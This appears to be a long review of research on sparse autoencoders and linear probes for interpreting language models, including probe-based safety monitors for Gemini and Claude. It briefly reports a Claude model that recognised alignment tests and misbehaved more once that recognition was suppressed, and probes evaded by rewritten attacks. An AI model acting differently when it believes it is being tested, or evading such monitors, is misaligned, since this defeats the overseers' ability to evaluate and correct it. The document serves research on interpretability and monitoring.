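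Smith and colleagues conclude that the SAE discards relevant information. That is the most natural reading, but the probe may instead have learned a signal that works only on the training prompts, even though a better one was still present. Training a probe on reconstructions of the unfamiliar prompts would help distinguish these explanations. The extra chat training closed about half the gap for SAE probes but recovered only about a fifth of the out-of-distribution loss. Much of its benefit therefore probably came from latents that matched the concept better, and less from a more complete reconstruction.

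### Possible reasons for the failure

A classifier can learn noise that is specific to its training examples, accidental patterns that hold only for one kind of data, or the true signal. Both types of probe did almost perfectly on new prompts of the familiar kind, which rules out noise as the main problem. The SAE probes must have relied more on accidental patterns, and Smith and colleagues give four possible reasons:

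- Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts inside the model. Even a perfect SAE would then give a sparse probe little help.
- The SAE may have learned the relevant concepts imprecisely.
- The SAE may lack latents for some of these concepts, so that the probe has to approximate them with others.
- Accidental patterns may have latents that are just as clear as those for the true signal, in which case using few latents does not favour the true signal.

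Imprecise or missing latents would be faults of current SAEs, which better training might correct. The reconstruction test supports this explanation, because performance fell even when the probe could use every coordinate. If harmful intent is not a simple combination of concepts, it is less clear whether SAEs are at fault. The team would consider this a fundamental problem with SAEs, since people want to detect exactly such concepts. But harmful intent may also be a vague idea that depends on who labels the data, although a linear probe's success on other datasets would then be surprising. Accidental patterns with clear latents would be the easiest problem to fix, because a person could read the latents' labels and exclude those latents. The team had already done something similar by cleaning the data. They suspect that several of these reasons apply at once.

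A commenter on the post suggested that the model may represent harm in a way that closely but not exactly matches the benchmark's definition. An SAE that correctly found the model's representation could then still lose to a probe fitted to the benchmark's labels. The commenter proposed testing whether latents predict the model's behaviour, such as whether it will refuse a request. This would be a fairer test of SAEs as a way to understand a model, but a company that wants to block harmful requests needs to detect them by its own definition of harm.

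### The decision to deprioritise SAE research

One experiment would not have been enough to change the team's direction, and Smith and colleagues also cite AxBench, the 113-dataset study by Kantamneni and colleagues, and work by Farrell and others in which SAEs did poorly at removing knowledge from a model. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had found that linear probes were better than SAE probes at detecting deception. This evidence is not fully independent, since Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both the DeepMind test and the 113-dataset study. The SAE successes that included clear baselines mostly came from narrow tasks with simple concepts, and the team argued that good uses should be easier to find if SAEs were a major advance.

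The DeepMind team concluded that SAEs were unlikely to transform interpretability soon and might never do so, and that the field had probably invested too much in them. They still considered SAEs useful for exploring unexplained behaviour, and did not say that everyone should stop working on them. They wanted future research to study the known defects instead of making small improvements in the balance between sparsity and reconstruction error. The team planned to compare different versions of a model, and to study models deliberately trained to deceive and models that reason at length before answering.

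### Reactions from other researchers

Tom McGrath of Goodfire, the company behind the Rakuten detector, objected that unsupervised learning is the only way to learn something new. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, replied that researchers had hoped that SAEs, besides discovering new things, would represent concepts crisply and break activations down completely. He still found discovery promising, but thought the experiments counted against the other two hopes.

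Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objected that the experiment tested whether classifiers transfer better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, which is not specifically a claim about SAEs. Even if an SAE broke activations down perfectly, he argued, a probe on a few of its latents might not transfer better than an ordinary one. Smith's team partly agreed, writing that they were no longer sure whether even an ideal SAE should outperform an ordinary probe. But Marks's argument does not explain the reconstruction result, because that test did not limit the probe to a few concepts.

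Nanda replied that he would have been satisfied with a slightly worse score, but that a large gap suggested the SAEs had not found the right concepts. His argument is convincing for probes that use a single latent, but less so for those that use five or more latents, where the gap was mostly small.

Marks thought a fairer test would let a person use the meaning of the latents to decide which ones a classifier may rely on. He and his colleagues had done this with a classifier that predicted professions from biographies, removing its reliance on gender without any data labelled for gender. It later turned out that simply deleting gendered words worked well on the same task. Marks accepted that the task had been easier than expected, but still saw a use for interpretability where nobody can collect data that separate a wanted cue from an unwanted one. Another commenter doubted that such cases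 would be common if people put as much effort into the data as into interpretability.

Arthur Conmy, one of the post's authors, had become less optimistic about interpretability more broadly. Another reply, apparently also from the team, said that SAEs, like clustering algorithms, are useful for a first look at the data, but that supervised methods usually work better once someone has a hypothesis.

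### The team's later course

By September 2025, according to Robert Wiblin's introduction to an interview for the *80,000 Hours* podcast, Nanda thought the most ambitious vision of mechanistic interpretability was probably dead because he saw no path to a deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking.

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) turned this view into a strategy. The team stopped aiming for a complete explanation of neural networks. They proposed trying the simplest methods first and judging methods by proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for a longer-term safety goal. They wrote that they had learned little about the value of SAEs in the six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, because they had measured reconstruction error and sparsity without knowing how much error a useful SAE could have. They now recommended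 SAEs for discovering unexpected things, and purpose-built datasets for studying something already identified. They acknowledged the Rakuten detector as an interesting counterexample, despite its English-only result.

Their main example was an audit of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misbehaviour on the company's existing alignment tests but was good at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for this recognition, the misbehaviour rate rose to about 8%. The vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. Directions computed from very few examples can therefore work better than Anthropic's 2024 experiment suggested. Subtracting the vector could also have caused some misbehaviour directly, but Google DeepMind considers this unlikely.

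One commenter argued that the strategy's requirement of a clear route to impact within about ten years would steer researchers away from major scientific discoveries, whose uses are hard to predict. The team conceded that this might be true, but thought that curiosity-driven research already attracted more people than its value justified.

Later that month, the team released SAEs for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, which have between 270 million and 27 billion parameters (Google DeepMind, *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, December 2025). Every SAE for a base model has a counterpart with further training for the chat model, in line with the team's March recommendation. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, explain the release as a response to a surge of work that uses SAEs to study how models carry out complex behaviour. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* states that basic research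 on SAEs remains a low priority. The team's page of *GDM Interp Progress Updates* lists five posts from June 2026, none with SAEs in its title, on subjects such as models' awareness of being tested and the effects of fine-tuning on safety.

### Probes as monitors in 2026

Smith's team had also predicted that linear probes could monitor the most capable models with little computation. By early 2026, Google was using activation probes in its public Gemini products, and Anthropic had developed a similar system for Claude. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes a probe that screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. The system adds only about 1% to the computation required. The accompanying paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, reports combining linear probes with separate classifiers to make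 the system harder to evade.

However, a plain linear probe was not good enough for Gemini. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, then tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens. In these prompts, a harmful request might appear before, after or within a large amount of code.

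| Detector | Attacks missed in long prompts | False alarms on ordinary long prompts | Overall weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 99.13% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.73% | 13.55% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe | 87.88% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe with short windows | 3.03% | 1.23% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 6.06% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

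The overall error also covers short prompts and conversations, and gives false alarms on ordinary requests ten times the weight of missed attacks. Averaging fails because the rest of a long prompt drowns out the harmful part. If 100 tokens score 5 each and 900,000 score −1, the average is still about −1. Taking the highest moving average finds the harmful part, but a long harmless prompt also has more chances to produce a high value somewhere. The windowed probe looks for a high score within any ten consecutive tokens:

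$$s = \max_t \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} a_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} a_j}$$

Here $v_j$ is the score of token $j$ and $a_j$ is its learned attention weight. Kramár and colleagues used this probe for the clear cases and sent the uncertain 8% to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination had a lower error than either alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide. The windowed probe by itself still missed 42% of the attacks that another Gemini model had rewritten to avoid detection.

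The 0.999 result from March 2025 is therefore weak evidence of how well a linear probe would work in production. That experiment covered a different kind of harm, and Smith's team had avoided long prompts that disguise harmful requests because they slowed the work down. Long prompts would have left SAE probes much more room to improve on a plain linear probe. The main comparison by Kramár and colleagues does not include an SAE probe, which would now also have to compete with the windowed design.

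## Interpretability scores on randomly initialised transformers

An SAE can perform worse than a probe or a prompt and still have readable latents. The usual evidence for readability is the auto-interpretability score. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether that score depends on anything a language model has learned. They trained SAEs on transformers with random weights and scored the latents. In the larger models, the average scores were about as high as in trained ones, although the latents from the random models were much simpler.

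The idea of testing with random weights comes from research on image classifiers, where a saliency map marks the pixels that mattered most to a classifier's answer. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) replaced a classifier's learned weights with random ones and found that some popular methods still produced almost the same maps, so those maps could not be explaining what the classifier had learned. The SAE result is milder, because the latents changed and only their average scores stayed similar.

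### Five versions of each model

Heap and colleagues used Pythia, a family of open language models whose developers also published the weights from before training. They tested five sizes, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, each in five versions:

- **Trained:** the ordinary model.
- **Re-randomised, including embeddings:** random numbers replace every weight, with the same mean and variance as in the trained weight matrix. This also covers the embeddings, the vectors that stand for each token at the model's input.
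- **Re-randomised, excluding embeddings:** the same, except that the trained embeddings and the matrix that turns the last layer into word predictions stay in place.
- **Step 0:** the weights that the model had before its training began.
- **Control:** the trained model, but with fresh random noise in place of the embedding each time a token occurs. The word "small" then has a different vector at every occurrence, so no latent can learn to recognise it.

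The re-randomised versions keep the scale of the trained weights, which can differ greatly from the scale at step 0. This probably explains why they resembled the trained model more closely than the step 0 model did on several measures. The version with trained embeddings also keeps some learned information, which can matter a great deal. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (Zhong and Andreas, 2024) showed that a random transformer can learn some algorithmic tasks when only its embeddings are trained. Heap's team did not train embeddings this way, and its other two random versions contain no learned embeddings.

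The SAE was trained normally in every version, whereas some later studies fix part of the SAE's weights at random values. Most of the SAEs were TopK SAEs with 32 active latents per token and 64 times as many latents as the residual stream has dimensions, or 262,144 latents for the largest model. Each SAE was trained on 100 million tokens of text.

### Fuzzing and detection

For each SAE, the team sampled 100 latents and had Meta's open model Llama 3.1 70B describe each one from passages that activated it. In a test called fuzzing, they then gave the same model the description and a passage with some tokens marked, and asked it to judge whether the marked tokens activate the latent.

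One latent in the trained 6.9B model has the description "The color 'black'", with a note that the word often modifies a noun. A correctly marked passage might have marks around "Black" in "the Black Panthers", and an incorrectly marked one around "Panthers". If the judge reliably tells the two kinds apart, the AUROC is close to 1. This latent scored 0.993.

Fuzzing takes less compute than the older method of predicting how active a latent is on every token, and the two methods' results correlate. In a second test, detection, the judge sees a passage with no tokens marked and decides whether it contains any activating token. The trained and random versions also scored similarly on this test.

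Both tests are easy when a latent is active on a single word. The judge only has to compare the marked word with the description, so a list of words can be enough. In the fully re-randomised 6.9B model, one latent's description lists "core, literature, meals, and fog" as words for central aspects, academic works, food and weather. The words have nothing obvious in common, but the latent scored 0.915.

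### How close the scores were

The gap between the trained and random versions narrowed as models grew. The random versions had relatively low scores in the 70M model, but their curves overlapped with the trained model's at 6.9B. Scores rose with model size in every version except the control, which stayed near chance. Heap and colleagues suggest that the larger SAEs used for larger models have more specific latents, which are easier to describe. Depth mattered mainly in the smaller models. Scores tended to fall towards the later layers in the 70M, 160M and 410M models, while the 1B model showed no overall decline.

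The paper shows these results as curves and also gives individual scores for 80 latents of the 6.9B model, 16 from each version, with two from each of eight layers. The table averages these scores separately for the earlier and later layers. It also includes token entropy, which measures how many different tokens a latent responds to.

| Version of Pythia-6.9B | Fuzzing score, layers 0–12 | Fuzzing score, layers 16–28 | Token entropy, layers 0–12 | Token entropy, layers 16–28 |
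|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| Re-randomised, excluding embeddings | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Re-randomised, including embeddings | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Step 0 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Control | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

Averaged over all layers, the trained model scores 0.85 and the three random versions score 0.87, 0.87 and 0.84. In the later layers, the random versions score higher than the trained one. Each number is based on only eight latents, so that lead could be due to chance. Another plausible explanation is that the later layers of a trained model contain more abstract latents, which are harder to describe in a sentence.

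Some individual cases suggest that the descriptions are a large part of the problem. One latent in layer 28 of the trained model is active on the company name Procter & Gamble in all five of its printed passages. Llama described it as short fragments of words, and it scored 0.713. In the fully re-randomised model, a latent in layer 16 is active on the fragment "cou", as in "couple" and the French "découvrir". Llama described it as polite expressions of gratitude, and it scored 0.946. A person reading the passages would rank the first latent as more interpretable than the second.

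On the 1B model, very small SAEs with only twice as many latents as dimensions and four active per token got about the same auto-interpretability scores as the standard SAEs, although they reconstructed the activations much worse, as expected. Even without the results on random transformers, this suggests that the scores are a poor guide to an SAE's quality.

Heap's SAEs may have been trained on too little text. The largest had 16 times as many latents as the smaller Gemma Scope SAEs but learned from one-fortieth as much text. Latents for rare and abstract concepts might need more text than latents for single words, so the shortage could hide some of the trained model's advantage. The team got similar results when they repeated the experiment with a billion tokens on the 70M and 410M models, but they did not repeat it on the 6.9B model, where the trained and random models' scores were closest.

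### Reconstruction and loss recovered

Explained variance and the similarity between original and reconstructed activations also did not clearly separate the trained model from the random ones. Both were often far worse for the control, so these measures are sensitive to a complete lack of structure in the input.

Loss recovered, the usual measure of how well a model still predicts text from an SAE's reconstruction, does not work for this comparison. Its formula is

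$$R = \frac{L_{\mathrm{zero}} - L_{\mathrm{SAE}}}{L_{\mathrm{zero}} - L_{\mathrm{orig}}}$$

$L_{\mathrm{orig}}$ is the model's ordinary prediction loss, $L_{\mathrm{SAE}}$ is its loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activations, and $L_{\mathrm{zero}}$ is its loss when the activations are set to zero. If a trained model has losses of 2.5, 2.8 and 10.5, the SAE recovers $(10.5 - 2.8)/(10.5 - 2.5)$, or 96%, of the loss. A randomly initialised model does little better than guessing among some 50,000 tokens, so its loss is about 10.8 whatever happens to its activations. $L_{\mathrm{zero}} - L_{\mathrm{SAE}}$ and $L_{\mathrm{zero}} - L_{\mathrm{orig}}$ are then both close to zero, which makes their ratio meaningless.

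### Token entropy

Heap and colleagues had expected random models to produce simple latents tied to particular words. To check this, they measured how widely each latent's activity spreads over different tokens. They took the passages that activate a latent most strongly and added up its activation on each distinct token. If $p_t$ is token $t$'s share of the total, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

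A latent that is active only on "small" has an entropy of 0. If 90% of its activity is on "small" and 10% on "tiny", the entropy is 0.47 bits. If its activity is spread equally over "small", "tiny", "little" and "miniature", the entropy is 2 bits. The values in the table appear to be rescaled, so they can be compared with each other but not with these examples.

Entropy separated the trained and random models much better than the interpretability scores did. It rose with depth in the trained model, as expected if later layers combine many words into broader concepts, but was generally lower in the random models and did not rise. Many of the random models' latents, even in late layers, were active on a single item such as "vegetables", the dollar sign or the ampersand, and the ampersand latent, in layer 28, scored a perfect 1.000.

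The control's latents had consistently high entropy but followed no pattern that anyone could describe, so high entropy alone does not make a latent meaningful. The trained model differed in having a group of latents with both high entropy and a good score. Among the 80 latents with printed values, nine from the trained model have an entropy above 0.4, and four of these also score above 0.8. One responds to house numbers and similar figures in addresses and documents. Another responds to parts of celebrities' surnames, including Dunham, Jolie and Colman. None of the 48 latents from the random models has an entropy above 0.37, and the two with the highest entropy score only 0.66 and 0.62. An average score hides this difference because it combines the abstract latents with the single-word ones.

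Entropy also misses some kinds of abstraction. A latent might be active on the word "bank" only when it means a lender, which requires understanding the sentence, but its entropy would be 0, the same as for a latent that is active on every "bank". Heap and colleagues call entropy only an indirect measure of abstractness.

### Why a random network can give readable latents

The simplest explanation is that text is already sparse and random layers leave much of that sparsity intact. Let the columns of a matrix $D$ be the directions of many features, and let $\mathbf{z}$ list how strongly each one is present, with zeros almost everywhere. The input to a layer is $\mathbf{x} = D\mathbf{z}$. Multiplying by a random weight matrix $W$ gives

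$$W\mathbf{x} = W(D\mathbf{z}) = (WD)\mathbf{z}$$

The directions change from $D$ to $WD$, but the sparse vector $\mathbf{z}$ stays the same, so an SAE trained on $W\mathbf{x}$ can learn the new directions and recover the old features.

At the input of a language model, the features can be the tokens themselves. Each position has exactly one token, so $\mathbf{z}$ has a single 1 and tens of thousands of zeros. This description holds even when the embeddings are random, because each token has the same vector every time it occurs. In the control, a token's vector changes at every occurrence, so there is no fixed $D$ to recover.

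Transformers also have nonlinear steps, which complicate the argument. If only one feature is active, with strength $s$, a ReLU layer without biases gives $\mathrm{ReLU}(sW\mathbf{d}) = s\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W\mathbf{d})$, so the feature still has one fixed direction. With two active features, the output is generally not the sum of the outputs for each feature alone. For example, if the features contribute (1, −1) and (−0.5, 2), ReLU turns their sum into (0.5, 1), but applying ReLU to each and then adding gives (1, 2). The argument becomes less exact as more features are active at once.

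Random layers may also add sparse structure. To test this, Heap's team generated artificial data from 512 features in 256 dimensions, with about five features active at a time, and compared it with Gaussian noise. On the raw data, SAEs needed far less activity to reconstruct the sparse data than the noise. After both passed through a small, random two-layer network, the difference was much smaller because the noise had become easier to reconstruct sparsely. The same kind of network also made pretrained word vectors easier to reconstruct sparsely.

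These toy experiments show that both explanations are possible, but not which one accounts for the results in transformers. The control hints that random networks preserve structure from the text, because high interpretability scores require a consistent link between activations and words, which such networks can preserve but could hardly create. A network that turned noise into sparse activations could improve reconstruction, but nobody could describe the resulting latents in terms of the text.

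### Earlier random models and the reception

Bricken and colleagues had already used a randomly initialised one-layer transformer as a control for SAEs in *Towards Monosemanticity*. Many of the latents from the random model were active on a single token, such as "span", "file" or "nature". Others were active on seemingly arbitrary parts of LaTeX or code, and the team could not find sensible descriptions for them. Interpretability scores separated the trained model from the random one quite well. Heap and colleagues see no contradiction with their own results, since the gap between trained and random models was also clearer in their smallest models.

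In 2024, Karvonen and colleagues had found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from models trained on chess games than from randomly initialised ones. Heap's team argues that sparsity and meaning go together in language, where a word such as "serendipitous" is rare and has its own meaning, but that a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare. The studies also used different measures. Karvonen's team could check latents against facts about the board, while a fuzzing score only measures how well a latent matches its own description.

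The first version of the paper appeared in January 2025, shortly after AxBench, and some readers thought it seriously undermined SAEs. The title of a forum thread, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?*, compares it to a well-known brain-imaging study that found apparent activity in a dead salmon. Several replies blamed the evaluation method. One commenter pointed out that single-token latents are the easiest to describe, and that all the random-model examples in the paper's appendix were single-token latents. They had also found a latent that tracked a token's position in the text, and did not expect an SAE to find one in a random transformer. Another reply predicted that latents from random networks would prove much worse on closer inspection, and the entropy results largely support this.

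A different reply is that the result holds but does not show that the latents are wrong. A random network preserves some of the structure in text, so an SAE that finds a latent for "vegetables" has described the activations correctly. Heap and colleagues allow for this reading, since an SAE might faithfully describe the simple computation that even a random network performs. But SAEs are supposed to explain what a model has learned, and a word detector that works equally well before training explains none of that. The reply therefore supports the latents as descriptions of activations, but not the use of their average score as evidence about learning. Some individual latents do provide such evidence. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge latent responds to pictures as well as words, which token identity cannot explain.

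The paper was originally titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. Its early conclusion called latents from random and trained models "approximately equally interpretable" as measured by auto-interpretability, but the title didn't mention that measure. The revised version, which the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) accepted for 2026, is titled *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. It limits the similarity to many settings rather than all, calls the usual scores useful but insufficient, and recommends routine comparisons with random models. The evidence supports this narrower claim much better, although even the new title is too broad for the smallest models.

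### Measures that separate trained from random models

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) followed up with other measures. The team trained SAEs with about 16,000 latents on layer 10 of Pythia-1B, once with the model's trained weights and once with its weights from step 0. Auto-interpretability scores were again close, with the trained model slightly ahead. The team used detection instead of fuzzing, which may explain part of the difference from the original study.

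SAE probes showed a clearer advantage for the trained model. On the random model, they did about as well as individual coordinates of the residual stream, or worse. But some of the trained model's advantage comes from the model rather than the SAE, because an ordinary probe on the residual stream was also more accurate with the trained weights (94% compared with 84%). Measuring how much training improves the SAE's contribution would require comparing each SAE with the raw activations of the same model.

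Two other tests, which remove selected latents and measure the effect on classifiers, gave opposite results. The trained model did better at removing an unwanted cue, such as gender from a classifier for professions, while the random model did better at disrupting one classifier without affecting others. Karvonen and colleagues warn against giving much weight to the second result because classifiers on the random model are less accurate to begin with. Chanin later found, in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, that both tests are too unreliable for evaluating SAEs.

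*SAEBench* also offers a replacement for loss recovered. It compares the model's next-token predictions before and after a change, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D$, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical:

$$S = 1 - \frac{D(P_{\mathrm{SAE}}\,\|\,P_{\mathrm{orig}})}{D(P_{\mathrm{zero}}\,\|\,P_{\mathrm{orig}})}$$

This metric is meaningful even when the original predictions are useless, because it measures only whether the reconstruction preserves them. SAEs on the trained model scored significantly higher than those on the random model. However, a random model's predictions barely change even when its activations are set to zero, so the reconstruction has little to preserve.

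A measure of how latents depend on each other comes closer to what a model has learned. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, used one SAE for the input of a model component and another for its output, then calculated how much each output latent changes when an input latent changes slightly:

$$J_{ij} = \frac{\partial f_i^{\mathrm{out}}}{\partial f_j^{\mathrm{in}}}$$

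If each output latent depends on only a few input latents, most entries of this matrix, the Jacobian, are close to zero. The Jacobians were always sparser for trained transformers than for re-randomised ones. The difference also appeared with ordinary SAEs, but was smaller than with SAEs trained to make the Jacobian sparse. Unlike an auto-interpretability score, this measure concerns the computation between two points in the model, and a random network has no learned computation.

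A third approach is to retrain an SAE from a different random start and check whether the same latents appear. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2. They counted a latent as recurring in another SAE if that SAE had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the latent's. On average, a latent recurred in about 75% of the other SAEs. When GPT-2 had random weights, latents could still get high detection scores, but they did not recur.

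That result complicates the idea that SAEs on random models simply recover the words in the text, because one might expect them to recover the same words each time. The SAEs may have differed because GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens and each SAE had only about 16,000 latents, so different SAEs could select or combine different words. In the trained model, too, the unstable latents were more superficial. Their descriptions mentioned substrings in 38.9% of cases, compared with 11.3% for stable latents.

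Recurrence is still an imperfect test of whether a latent reflects something learned. The unstable latents in the trained model did not recur individually, but together they covered much the same part of the activation space in each SAE. Some of them may therefore be different ways of dividing up real structure, and a strict recurrence test would discard them along with the noise.

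## Sparse autoencoders with randomly fixed weights

Heap's team randomised the language model and trained the SAE as usual. In February 2026, Korznikov and colleagues instead left the language model intact, fixed some of the SAE's weights at random values and trained the rest. If a score barely drops when half of the SAE cannot learn, that score is poor evidence that this half normally learns anything. They report in their abstract that the partly random SAEs "match" fully trained ones in interpretability, probing and causal editing. Some of the numbers are close, but most of the close ones come from a version whose supposedly random half can still learn a great deal.

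### A test with known features

The first experiment uses no language model. Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random directions $\mathbf{f}_i$ in a 100-dimensional space, treated them as the true features, and generated artificial activations from them:

$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_{i=1}^{3200} b_i\, c_i\, \mathbf{f}_i$$

Here $b_i$ is 1 when a feature is present and 0 otherwise, and $c_i$ is its strength, typically around 1. About 20 features are present at a time. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, so they could have learned the correct solution. This test used 32 times as many features as dimensions, while earlier synthetic tests mostly used about twice as many. The higher ratio is closer to that of SAEs trained on language models.

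The group counted a feature as recovered if some decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with it. When all features were equally frequent, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained roughly 70% of the variance but recovered almost none of the 3,200 features. BatchTopK recovered 3, while TopK recovered 99.9% of them.

In the more realistic setting, the most common features occur in about one sample in 16 and the rarest in about one in 316,000. All four designs had an explained variance of about 0.71. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered only 7 to 9%, almost all of them among the most common.

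These percentages give a very rare feature the same weight as a common one. In this test, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all occurrences, and the most common 43% account for almost 99%. This makes it less surprising that an SAE with so few correct directions reconstructs well, and TopK's 43% looks much better when measured by occurrences. But the rare features may be the ones a researcher wants, and finding them lowers the loss only slightly.

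The task is also hard because the features interfere with each other. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.1 in magnitude, so 20 active features add interference of about $\sqrt{20} \times 0.1 \approx 0.45$ to the signal for an absent one. Even an encoder that used the true directions would give around 40 absent features a value above 1, the typical strength of a feature that is present. TopK's near-perfect result shows that the features can still be found, at least when they are equally frequent. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this result to the fixed quota of latents per sample, which leaves less room for alternative solutions. Their explanation is a little odd, because the number of features present varies from sample to sample, and BatchTopK was designed for that situation.

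TopK also came closest to the true features when the group tested the four designs on SynthSAEBench, where features are correlated. But this does not justify more trust in TopK SAEs on language models, where partly random TopK SAEs again scored close to fully trained ones.

The recovery measure uses only decoder directions. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) points out that an SAE can place a decoder direction correctly while the encoder almost never selects that latent. A feature that counts as recovered may therefore be useless as a detector. In the paper's experiments, the decoder direction's cosine similarity with the true feature had a correlation of 0.66 with the specificity of the effect of removing the latent.

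### Three partly random SAEs

The second experiment used real activations, mainly from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on 500 million tokens of web text and compared them with three baselines:

- The frozen decoder keeps its random directions throughout training, while the encoder learns.
- The frozen encoder keeps its random detection directions, while training adjusts the latents' thresholds and the decoder.
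- The soft-frozen decoder can turn away from its random start, but each direction must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with it. If a training step goes too far, the procedure moves the direction back to the limit. The encoder learns freely.

The interpretability score is GPT-4o-mini's accuracy in the detection test on 200 randomly chosen latents, where guessing gives 0.5. The group trained SAE probes on the one or five latents with the largest mean difference. The labels included professions, languages and news topics.

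The editing test comes from RAVEL, a benchmark of factual attributes. For example, the SAE encodes the token "Paris" in a sentence about where the city is. A trained mask selects some of the latents, and their values from the token "Tokyo" replace those from "Paris". The decoder turns the result back into activations, and the model continues the text. If the edit succeeds, the model's output places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. The score is the average of how often the chosen attribute changes as intended and how often the others stay the same.

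The table shows the results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160.

| Version | Explained variance | Interpretability | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.90 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.87–0.88 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | – | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | – | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

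The frozen decoder in the table has a small advantage. The group drew the decoder's directions from a distribution with the same covariance as the real activations, so they already reflect something about the model. With directions drawn uniformly, the decoder's explained variance was only 0.430.

### Whether the baselines match trained SAEs

The abstract reports baseline scores of 0.87 for interpretability, 0.69 for probing and 0.73 for editing, against 0.90, 0.72 and 0.72 for the trained SAE. No single baseline does this well on all three. The probing score comes from the frozen decoder, which scores 0.55 in editing, and the editing score comes from the soft-frozen decoder, which scores 0.66 in probing. Even at other sparsity levels, the frozen decoder reached only about 0.6 in editing, against 0.72 to 0.74 for the trained SAE. Results were similar for JumpReLU SAEs, with an explained variance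 of 0.58 for the frozen decoder and 0.85 for the trained SAE.

The editing scores make the methods look more similar than they are because an edit with no effect scores about 0.5. Such an edit never changes the intended attribute (0) but always leaves the others alone (1), and the score is the average of the two. For example, training failed so badly for one baseline on Llama-3-8B that it explained none of the variance and its probes were at chance, yet it scored 0.485 in editing. The trained SAE in the table scores 0.22 above 0.5, the frozen encoder 0.14 above and the frozen decoder only 0.05 above.

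Korznikov and colleagues repeated the comparison at layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, and trained SAEs and baselines again had very similar editing scores. But the trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53 at these layers. Editing hardly worked with any SAE, so the similar scores are not evidence of what training does or doesn't add.

The interpretability and probing scores both depend on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines. The baselines with a frozen or soft-frozen decoder still have a trained encoder, so it is not very surprising that their latents are interpretable. The frozen-encoder baseline is a stricter test. About 30% of its latents had an interpretability score above 0.7, far fewer than one would expect from an SAE with an average score of 0.90. Its probes also scored lower than the trained SAE's, by 0.08 with one latent and 0.12 with five.

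The frozen encoder's results are still a problem for anyone who relies on these scores. A random direction with a learned threshold can evidently be a passable detector. Some of the latents in the two baselines that the group inspected also looked quite abstract, such as those for words expressing kindness, for future events and deadlines, and for the names of sports teams. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that dictionary size explains much of this. Among 73,728 latents, some will line up with a concept by chance, and a one-latent probe picks the most promising of them. Its accuracy can therefore be well above 0.5 even if no latent learned the concept.

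Small differences in probing scores are also hard to interpret, because the group trained each version only three times. On Llama-3-8B, the frozen decoder's one-latent score was 0.057 below the trained SAE's. This difference was not statistically significant, but that is weak evidence that the two are equal. The losses in explained variance, by contrast, were significant for every baseline.

The experiments support the claim that a high score on these tests does not prove that an SAE has learned the model's features. The group's summary on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and papers, goes too far in saying that SAEs are "barely better than random baselines", because completely fixing the decoder removes a third of the explained variance and most of the success in editing.

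### How much a soft-frozen decoder can learn

The same summary describes the key components of the baselines as "randomly initialized and never trained". That is true of the two fully frozen versions, but the soft-frozen decoder does train, within a limit that is looser than it sounds. Let $\mathbf{r}$ be a latent's random starting direction and $\mathbf{u}$ any direction at right angles to it, both of length one. At the limit, the decoder direction can be

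$$\mathbf{d} = 0.8\,\mathbf{r} + 0.6\,\mathbf{u}$$

The new direction has length $\sqrt{0.64 + 0.36} = 1$. Its cosine with the start is 0.8, so it has turned by 37 degrees, and its cosine with $\mathbf{u}$, which training can set, is 0.6. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B's residual stream, two random directions typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{2304} \approx 0.02$, so 0.6 is nearly 30 times what chance would give.

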